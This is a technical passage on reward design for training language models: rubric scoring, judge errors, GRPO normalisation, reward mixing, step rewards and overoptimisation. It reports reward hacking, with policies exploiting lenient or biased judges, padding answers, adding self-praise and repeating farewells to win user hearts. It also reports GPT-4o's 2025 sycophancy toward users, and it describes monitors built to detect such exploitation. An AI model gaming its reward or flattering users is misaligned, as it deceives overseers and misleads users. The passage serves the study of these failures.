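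Li and colleagues therefore reward the critique as well. They use human critiques, which they have for 12,000 of their 60,000 comparisons, to train a second model that lists the points a sound critique should cover. A right verdict earns 1 plus a bonus for covering those points correctly, while a wrong verdict earns 0 however good its critique is. Removing the bonus raised the share of right verdicts that came with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%. They also used the judges to train policies. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the starting policy scored 84.8. Training with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts lowered the score to 83.7, while training with the new judge raised it to 87.1.

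In 2025, several groups began writing separate criteria, or rubrics, for each prompt and using them as rewards. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable answer and can also penalise faulty reasoning that a final-answer check would accept.

### The rubric formula

Mahmoud and colleagues give the formula in a form that allows for negative criteria, which describe faults:

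$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is the weight of the good points present plus the weight of the faults avoided, divided by the total weight.

Suppose someone has burned a finger on a pan and asks what to do. The policy answers: "Hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes, then cover it loosely with cling film. Keep an eye on it over the next few days."

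| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cool running water for 20 minutes | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Lists signs that the burn needs medical care | 3 | no | 0 |
| Advises a clean, loose covering | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Recommends butter or ice | −2 | no | 2 |

The reward is 7/10, or 0.7. If the judge mistakenly accepts "keep an eye on it" as a list of warning signs, the reward rises to 1.0, and the policy can no longer increase it by adding the missing advice.

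Under GRPO, a mistake on a minor criterion can do as much harm as a mistake on a major one. If one of eight otherwise equal answers gets undeserved credit, its advantage is the same whether the credit is worth 0.1 or 0.3, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

The formula also lets strengths offset faults. An answer that met all three positive criteria but recommended butter would score 0.8, more than the safe answer above. An empty answer would score 0.2 for not recommending butter.

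Gunjal and colleagues word every criterion positively, as in "avoids misinformation", and assign weights by category: 1.0 for essential points, 0.9 for pitfalls avoided, 0.7 for important points and 0.3 for optional ones. They compare a weighted sum of these criteria with a method that gives the judge the whole rubric and asks for a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall, but it doesn't show which criterion changed the reward. With one criterion, the weighted sum becomes the pass-or-fail reward used for mathematics.

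### Who writes the criteria

Experts write good rubrics but are expensive, so most training uses rubrics written by models. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They tested the resulting policies on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts. The policy trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Policies trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the model saw a reference answer while writing them and 32.0% when it didn't. The policy trained with a plain 1–10 rating scored 23.9%.

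Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer. A policy trained with a judge that rated each answer against the reference, without a rubric, scored 31.7%, about the same as one trained with rubrics written without a reference. In the main experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the finished policies, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge. But rubrics also helped on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where the best rubric method scored up to 7% higher in relative terms than the plain rating.

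A model that writes criteria from the prompt alone tends to describe good answers in general terms. Sun, Li and colleagues (*Support Vector Rubrics*, 2026) argue that useful criteria must separate two answers close in quality. They tested judges on RubricBench, a set of hard answer pairs in which superficial features often mislead. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B picked the better answer 55.2% of the time with no rubric, 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% with human rubrics.

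A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara tested two judges on hard pairs of answers and found that a randomly chosen rubric written by the judge itself changed accuracy by no more than 2 points. Rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly raised one judge's accuracy from 61.0% to 74.7%, and poorly rated ones lowered it to 49.3%. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the chosen answer from the rejected one, so some of this effect follows from how the rubrics were rated.

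Researchers can use preference data to find useful criteria without paying experts. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show a model the preferred and rejected answers and ask which criteria explain the choice. They keep a rubric only if a judge using it reproduces the original preference, then train a smaller model to write such rubrics from the prompt alone. Sun and colleagues instead build a shared bank of criteria from preference pairs and learn which six to use for each prompt. This raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on RubricBench to 82.8%, almost level with its score using human rubrics. On safety questions, it still scored well below the human-rubric result, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

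Xu and colleagues alternate between training the rubric writer and the judge, rewarding both when the final verdict matches the known preference. Kawabata and Sugawara also train the judge to recognise and ignore misleading rubrics. After a correction for length, policies trained on their judge's choices won 25.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, compared with 19.0% when the judge was trained on the same preferences without rubrics.

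### Checklists against more accurate reward models

The strongest evidence for rubrics as a training signal comes from the checklist study, which generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. Four small models first answered each instruction, and a larger model then listed the ways such answers could fail. The larger model also scored pairs of answers on each checklist item, with help from a program when an item could be checked exactly, such as the number of times a letter appears. The higher-scoring answer in each pair became the chosen one for DPO.

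The checklist method was compared with two specialised reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which predicted human preferences on RewardBench more accurately than the checklists did. Later studies used the same starting policy, so their results can go in the same table. IFEval and InFoBench test how well a policy follows instructions, and the other two columns show win rates on general requests, adjusted for style or length.

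| Source of the preference pairs | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Model judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Same judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Rubrics from Liu and colleagues | 79.5 | 83.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
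| Rubrics from Xu and colleagues | 80.4 | 83.7 | 59.5 | 42.5 |

The two model-judge rows give the most informative comparison, because the judge and scoring procedure were nearly the same. Adding checklists improved every result, including an 8-point gain on InFoBench. Training with checklists also produced a policy that followed instructions better than those trained with reward models, but the Skywork reward model gave better results on both tests of general requests. The instruction-following tests resemble checklists, which may favour a policy trained with checklists.

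Small gaps between rows from different studies mean little. When Liu and colleagues reran InFoBench, the starting policy and the checklist policy both scored 2 to 3 points lower than in the original study. How the researchers selected pairs could also matter. For checklists, they kept the pairs that differed most on at least one item, and for reward models, they kept the pairs with the largest difference in overall score.

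Benchmark accuracy can be as misleading for rubric-based judges as for ordinary reward models. The rubric writer and judge from Xu and colleagues produced the best policy in three of the four columns, but Sun and colleagues measured the pair's accuracy on RubricBench at 48.6%, no better than guessing.

### Separating a bad judge from a bad rubric

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving, either because the judge applies the rubric wrongly or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to tell these causes apart. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in separate runs on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. One model judged the answers during training. Afterwards, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers from the same policies against the same rubrics, so any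 gap between the scores had to come from the judges. To test the rubrics, the researchers asked the same three models to compare the policy before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

They first measured how often candidate judges disagreed with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained policy:

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
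|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call these figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but they are shares of all judgements, since each judge's two figures and its agreement with the panel add up to 100%. The chance of crediting a criterion that the answer fails is therefore higher than the false-positive figure in the table. Every judge made more false positives than false negatives.

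The weak training judge was GPT-4o mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. At checkpoints 25 steps apart, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

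Some new credits arise by chance because both the answers and the judgements vary between checkpoints, so the initial 39% overstates how much the policy had learned to exploit the judge. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise in wrong credits, since the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score stopped improving. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%, while the policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under the weak judge.

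The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied, as with "keep an eye on it" in the burn example. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should help with the first group, though the study did not test this.

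Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers would be if it had not seen the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no warning. (The untrained medical model scored at least 0.75 with the panel when it could read the rubric, about twice what any policy trained under the weak judge achieved without it.)

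### When a correctly applied rubric rewards worse answers

The strong judge removed most of the judging errors but did not fix the flaws in the rubric. After the medical run with that judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% without it. The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale rose from 4.56 to 5.63 for completeness but fell from 4.85 to 4.00 for factual correctness, from 5.91 to 4.82 for relevance and from 5.71 to 2.80 for conciseness. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

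The rubrics encouraged the policy to write more. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that check whether the answer is correct or avoids a fault made up 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault-avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

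This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it by changing the balance of criteria. Each configuration had only one training run. The judges in the second comparison were given no rubric, but they were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a short, accurate answer above a longer list containing several errors. The 78.4% partly reflects those instructions, and no people compared the answers.

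The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where faults account for 22.5% of the rubric weight. The overall rating there fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Among prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the judges without a rubric preferred the original policy 57% of the time.

The checklist study had a similar problem early on, when some policies started to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers added an item to every checklist, at the maximum weight, requiring a direct response with no excessive or off-topic material. This penalised the kind of padding that the medical rubrics mostly ignored. The study also used DPO on a fixed set of answers, so its policies could not keep sampling new answers until they found the judge's mistakes. Either difference could explain why checklists improved its policies on all five benchmarks, while rubric training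 made answers worse in the panel's view.

### Judges with a planted bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a known bias to the reward. One judge scored the answer against its rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a set format and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature on two datasets, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs.

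The table shows when exploitation began and the policy's final score on a related test. The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Dataset | Feature rewarded | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | certain words | 1.09 | step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | set format | 0.86 | step 301 | 27.3 |
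| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | blessings | 1.02 | step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 | 36.1 |

Without a planted bias, the final scores were 33.3 for VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions, and 47.4 for HealthBench. Policies found a bias sooner when the feature it favored already tended to appear in good answers, probably because ordinary training made that feature more common. The pattern holds within both datasets, though each has only three cases. Self-praise took longest to emerge and harmed performance most, leaving both policies worse than before training.

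Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly. The set format spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B could produce it only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In the repeated runs, bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 led to the same conclusions. Even 0.3 is a large reward for a single irrelevant feature, so these tests are better evidence of how a policy finds a bias than of how often this happens with ordinary judges.

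Because the starting points were known, Wang and colleagues could also test ways of detecting exploitation. They built an AI agent that compared answers from different stages of training but had no access to the separate bonus. It found all six cases, and its estimates fell outside the expected ranges by a total of only 11 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six.

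## Scaling, mixing and placing rewards within an answer

In the planted-bias experiments, the policy trained on the sum of a rubric score and a bonus. Many training runs add rewards this way. Developers have to decide how to scale each reward, how to combine them and which part of the answer each should affect. These choices can change what a policy learns even when every verdict is correct.

### Weighting hard and easy prompts

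Subtracting a group's average reward, or centring, does not change the expected update apart from its size. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does, because it changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the effect for pass-or-fail rewards. If $k$ of $G$ answers pass, GRPO's first update for the prompt is

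$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction that makes the passing answers more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the failing ones. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, multiplies the same difference by $\sigma^2$. For groups of eight, the multipliers are:

| Passing answers | With division ($\sigma$) | Without division ($\sigma^2$) |
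|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An evenly split group has the largest multiplier with or without the division. A group with one pass has 66% of the maximum with the division and 44% without it, so dividing shifts weight towards very hard and very easy prompts.

In large groups, the division also changes the goal of training. Without it, training maximises the policy's average pass rate, so a rise from 5% to 10% on one prompt counts as much as a rise from 50% to 55% on another. With it, the first rise counts nearly twice as much. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the pass rates of Llama-3.1-8B. Problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the increase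 was smaller, from 14.3% to 17.0%, because on such problems all eight answers often get the same verdict, and those groups contribute nothing to the update.

Even when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, small groups give too little credit for rare successes. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that GRPO underestimates the advantage of a correct answer on hard prompts. If the policy answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, a correct answer's advantage should be 4.36, but in a group of eight it can't exceed 2.65.

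How much this matters in practice is less clear. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts reached a 99% pass rate with the division and 88% without it, but each simulated policy had only one parameter per prompt. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes short runs of a real 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Two runs without this division or GRPO's adjustment for answer length reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. Repeated runs differed from each other by about as much as the methods did.

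### Limiting extreme scores

A reward model's score has no upper limit, so a policy may gain a great deal from a few answers with implausibly high scores. Clipping replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit, while squashing passes scores through a curve that flattens gradually. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends subtracting a reference answer's score from the new answer's score, then applying the logistic function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the predicted probability that the new answer would be preferred to the reference answer. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) instead uses the logarithm of that probability.

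| Score relative to the reference | Clipped at ±3 | Logistic | Log of logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −3 | 0.0003 | −8.00 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.05 | −3.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| +3 | +3 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| +8 | +3 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 |

An increase from 3 to 8 points above the reference adds 5 to the raw reward but only 0.05 to either squashed reward. The policy therefore gains more by improving its mediocre answers than its good ones. At the low end, the logistic function gives bad and worse answers nearly the same reward, while its logarithm keeps falling as answers get worse.

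The logarithm also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one answer scores 8 points above the reference for helpfulness and 3 below it for safety, while another scores 3 above for helpfulness and 1 above for safety. The first answer ranks higher on raw totals, 5 to 4. With the logarithm, the totals become −3.05 and −0.36, and the second answer ranks higher because a very high score on one quality can no longer make up for a bad score on the other.

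GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can undo all of this. If one answer scores 8 points higher than the other seven, which match the reference, its advantage is the same whether its reward is 8, 3 or 0.9997.

### How a second reward can change the winner

Most developers combine rewards with a weighted sum. For example, they might score each of two answers to a medical question by adding a judge's accuracy score, with a weight of 1, to a friendliness score, with a weight of 0.5.

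| | Accuracy | Friendliness | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Answer 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The less accurate answer now wins, even though accuracy's weight is unchanged and is twice that of friendliness. A reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. Accuracy separates these answers by 0.3 points, while friendliness separates them by 1 point (a weight of 0.5 times a difference of 2).

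Developers can correct for this by dividing each reward by its own standard deviation. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) measured the standard deviations on about 5% of the training data, then doubled the weight of the reward that mattered most. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) normalises each reward within every group before adding the rewards together. In the example, the higher score on each quality becomes +1 and the lower one −1, so answer 1 gets a total of 0.5 and the other answer gets −0.5. *LightningRL* (2026) uses the same approach to combine rewards for accuracy and generation speed.

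Adding the rewards before normalising them also loses information. Suppose a group has two answers, and one of them fails both checks. GRPO gives the other answer an advantage of +1 whether it passes one check or both. GDPO gives it +1 for passing one check and +2 for passing both, before a final rescaling across the batch.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, training with GDPO gave 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. When GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, accuracy was similar, at 29.3%, but the model never learned the format.

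Rewards can still have unequal influence after each is normalised separately. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues point out in *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) that a reward has no effect in groups where all its verdicts are the same. If a safety check gives differing verdicts in 4% of groups and a style score does in every group, the sum of squared advantages for safety is 4% of that for style. Their correction divides a reward's advantages by the square root of the share of groups in which its verdicts differ, which would multiply the safety advantages by five.

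When overlapping rewards are added together, they count for too much. For example, two friendliness scores that always agree, each with a weight of 0.5, act like one score with a weight of 1. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe, 2026) removes the correlation between rewards before adding them. But with two rewards, the method reached a lower training reward than GDPO, and when the two rewards were nearly identical, it pushed down the one with the smaller weight.

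### Gates and constraints

Changing a reward's weight may do little if one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the policy exceeded the limit, while lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

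Giving the length reward only for correct answers was more effective. With this gate, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The original model had scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time. The gate worked partly by relaxing the limit, since short wrong answers no longer earned any reward. On MATH, where the policy was already 93.9% accurate, the gate made no difference to accuracy.

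Developers can use a safety check as a gate by giving a reward of 0 to any answer that fails it. In the burn example, the answer that met every positive criterion but recommended butter would then score 0 instead of 0.8. If the check wrongly fails a good answer, that answer loses all its reward, and if it wrongly passes a harmful one, that answer keeps its full reward. Reward models also often give negative scores, so an unsafe answer set to 0 would score higher than a safe but clumsy answer that got −1.

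A constraint instead limits how often the policy may fail. If $c$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, developers maximise the average reward while keeping the average of $c$ below a limit $d$. In practice, the algorithm usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is within it. Developers then have to choose an acceptable failure rate, such as 1%, instead of guessing how much helpfulness should offset a harmful answer. The limit applies only to the average over the training prompts, though, and only to failures that the check detects.

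### Rewarding what users like

Users supply enormous numbers of verdicts for free, but these verdicts often measure something other than answer quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one such signal, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot could give a reply. About one reply in a thousand received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts.

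They then trained three policies that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced separate tasks rather than combining scores for the same answer.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
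| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell even though its weight stayed the same. People often react with a heart when they end a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The policies trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. With a weight of 0.3, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still writing. A more accurate reward model might not have prevented this, because farewells did attract hearts. Han and colleagues suggest a gate that rewards predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

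*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes similar problems with thumbs-up data. Users rarely rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so models that predicted thumbs-ups favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common.

Other biases came from the conversation rather than the latest reply. Some kinds of chat attracted more positive ratings than others, and the models relied too heavily on signs that the user was already satisfied. GRPO cancels any bonus that every answer to a prompt receives, but a model that relies on clues from the conversation may still compare the answers poorly. Meta therefore used the models' predictions only as extra scores when ranking outputs for rejection sampling.

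### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards together, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written principles and whether users like them. The update that made ChatGPT sycophantic added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. It also included changes involving memory, fresher data and other features. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

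OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The friendliness example shows how a new reward can weaken an existing one's influence even if the existing one's weight stays the same, although OpenAI has not said that this is what happened. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

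OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give some users the new model and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. These tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of verdict the new reward used, so if users liked being flattered, flattery would improve the results.

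Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy. The company launched the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

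OpenAI said only that each of the changes "may have played a part". It said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, emphasized too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account gave the rewards' weights or described training runs that each left out one change. The case is therefore good evidence that a combination of changes can cause sycophancy and pass the usual tests, but weaker evidence that the thumbs reward alone was responsible.

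### Judging each step

All these rewards apply to an answer as a whole. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when answer B to the pencil question passes, its faulty subtraction gets as much credit as its final "8". *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of judging only the outcome. In a long answer, a single verdict also doesn't show which part went wrong.

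A process reward model judges each step. It estimates the probability $q_t$ that step $t$ is correct, given the prompt and the steps so far. In the version that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, the reward for a step is the logarithm of this probability:

$$r_t = \log q_t$$

If three steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, their rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −1.61, so most of the penalty falls on the third step. But no step's reward can be above zero, so shorter solutions tend to have higher totals. Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each add up to −0.51, while three less certain steps at 0.90 add up to −0.32. Developers can avoid this by averaging the rewards or using only the lowest one.

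People can label training data for a process reward model by reading each solution and marking every step. This is slow, and some steps are hard to classify, such as a correct calculation that uses a wrong number from an earlier line. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that human labelling is difficult to scale.

The main automatic method for labeling steps samples several continuations from each step and records how many reach the right final answer. It needs only an answer key, but it measures whether the policy can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. A policy may recover from a bad step by starting again, or fail after a good one because the rest is too hard. Chance also adds noise. If one success in eight continuations is enough to mark a step as correct, a step whose continuations succeed 10% of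 the time gets that label 57% of the time. The method also takes a lot of compute, since eight continuations for each of ten steps means generating 80 more partial solutions.

Fan and colleagues train a judge without step labels. The judge writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on that prediction. Checking the steps carefully should make the prediction more accurate, so training should improve the step labels too. A judge with 4 billion parameters, trained on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong, performed strongly on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. However, like other judges rewarded only for their verdicts, it can be rewarded for a lucky guess.

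### When step rewards help

The case for step rewards is strongest in mathematics. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites several studies from 2024 in which process reward models improved reasoning more than models that judged only the outcome. But the best known of these, by Lightman and colleagues, used step scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. While developing R1, DeepSeek found a process reward model useful for ranking answers, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

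In principle, step rewards should help most on hard problems. If all eight answers fail, the outcome reward provides no signal, but step scores can still favour the attempt that got furthest. However, those scores, including any errors in them, then determine the whole update, and giving them a tiny weight under GRPO does not reduce their effect. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the central difficulty as adding step scores to GRPO without losing the reliability of a final check, because a process reward model can be biased or badly calibrated. Policies can also learn to exploit the model's errors, as the next section discusses.

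Agents, which act through a series of tool calls, could benefit even more, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. But step judges trained for one kind of task have so far transferred poorly to another. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has 984 test cases in which a judge must choose between a correct tool call and a plausible wrong one. Many open models, including process reward models trained on mathematics or web browsing, struggled to exceed 55% accuracy, when guessing would score 50%.

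Judges trained specifically on tool use did much better, but some of that skill didn't carry over to unfamiliar tasks. On those tasks, the performance of two judges trained by imitation fell by 20.4% and 13.6% in relative terms, while one trained with GRPO still improved. The labels are also noisy, because a reference solution may not be the only valid one, and a model that looks for the first mistake in a failed attempt may pick the wrong step. Li and colleagues had three models check each case, and the models' verdicts matched human judgement on 96 of 100 sampled cases. The benchmark measures how well judges recognise good steps, not whether an agent trained on their scores would improve.

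Developers can also place rewards more precisely without judging any steps. Many checks concern only a small part of an answer, such as the format of a tool call. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) run the policy over its own answer twice for each check, with and without the information that the check uses. They assign more of that check's reward where the policy's next-token predictions change most. On database queries, instructions with several requirements and tool calls, this method trained policies faster and gave better final results than the methods they compared it with, including GDPO, which spreads rewards evenly over the whole answer.

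## When training exploits the evaluator's errors

Training moves the policy towards whatever the evaluator scores highly, however developers scale and place the reward. Some high-scoring answers are good, and others are overrated. A method that searches harder for high scores finds more of both, and past some point it may find mostly overrated ones. Random checker errors mostly slow learning, but systematic errors can move the policy towards worse answers.

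### Picking the highest score

Selection can exploit an evaluator's errors even without training, as in best-of-n sampling, where the evaluator only picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. Suppose the intended reward of the answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an average score of 2.50 but an average intended reward of only 1.25. The remaining 1.25 is evaluator error, because an answer is more likely to be picked when its error raises its score.

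Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. If $X$ is the intended reward and $Z$ the error, both with a mean of 0, then an answer with score $s$ has an expected intended reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Errors of this kind weaken the effect of selection but never reverse it. Now suppose a second evaluator scores almost every answer correctly, but gives the highest score to one answer in a thousand whose intended reward is only average, at 0.

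| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Winning score, random error | Intended reward, random error | Intended reward, rare overrated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |

The second evaluator, which is wrong about 0.1% of answers, does better than the first when choosing among 16 or 100 answers. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and an overrated answer always wins. Rare errors can therefore do more damage than slight errors on every answer.

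For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it grows slowly with $n$. Sampling 1,000 answers instead of 16 only about triples it.

### The first measurements

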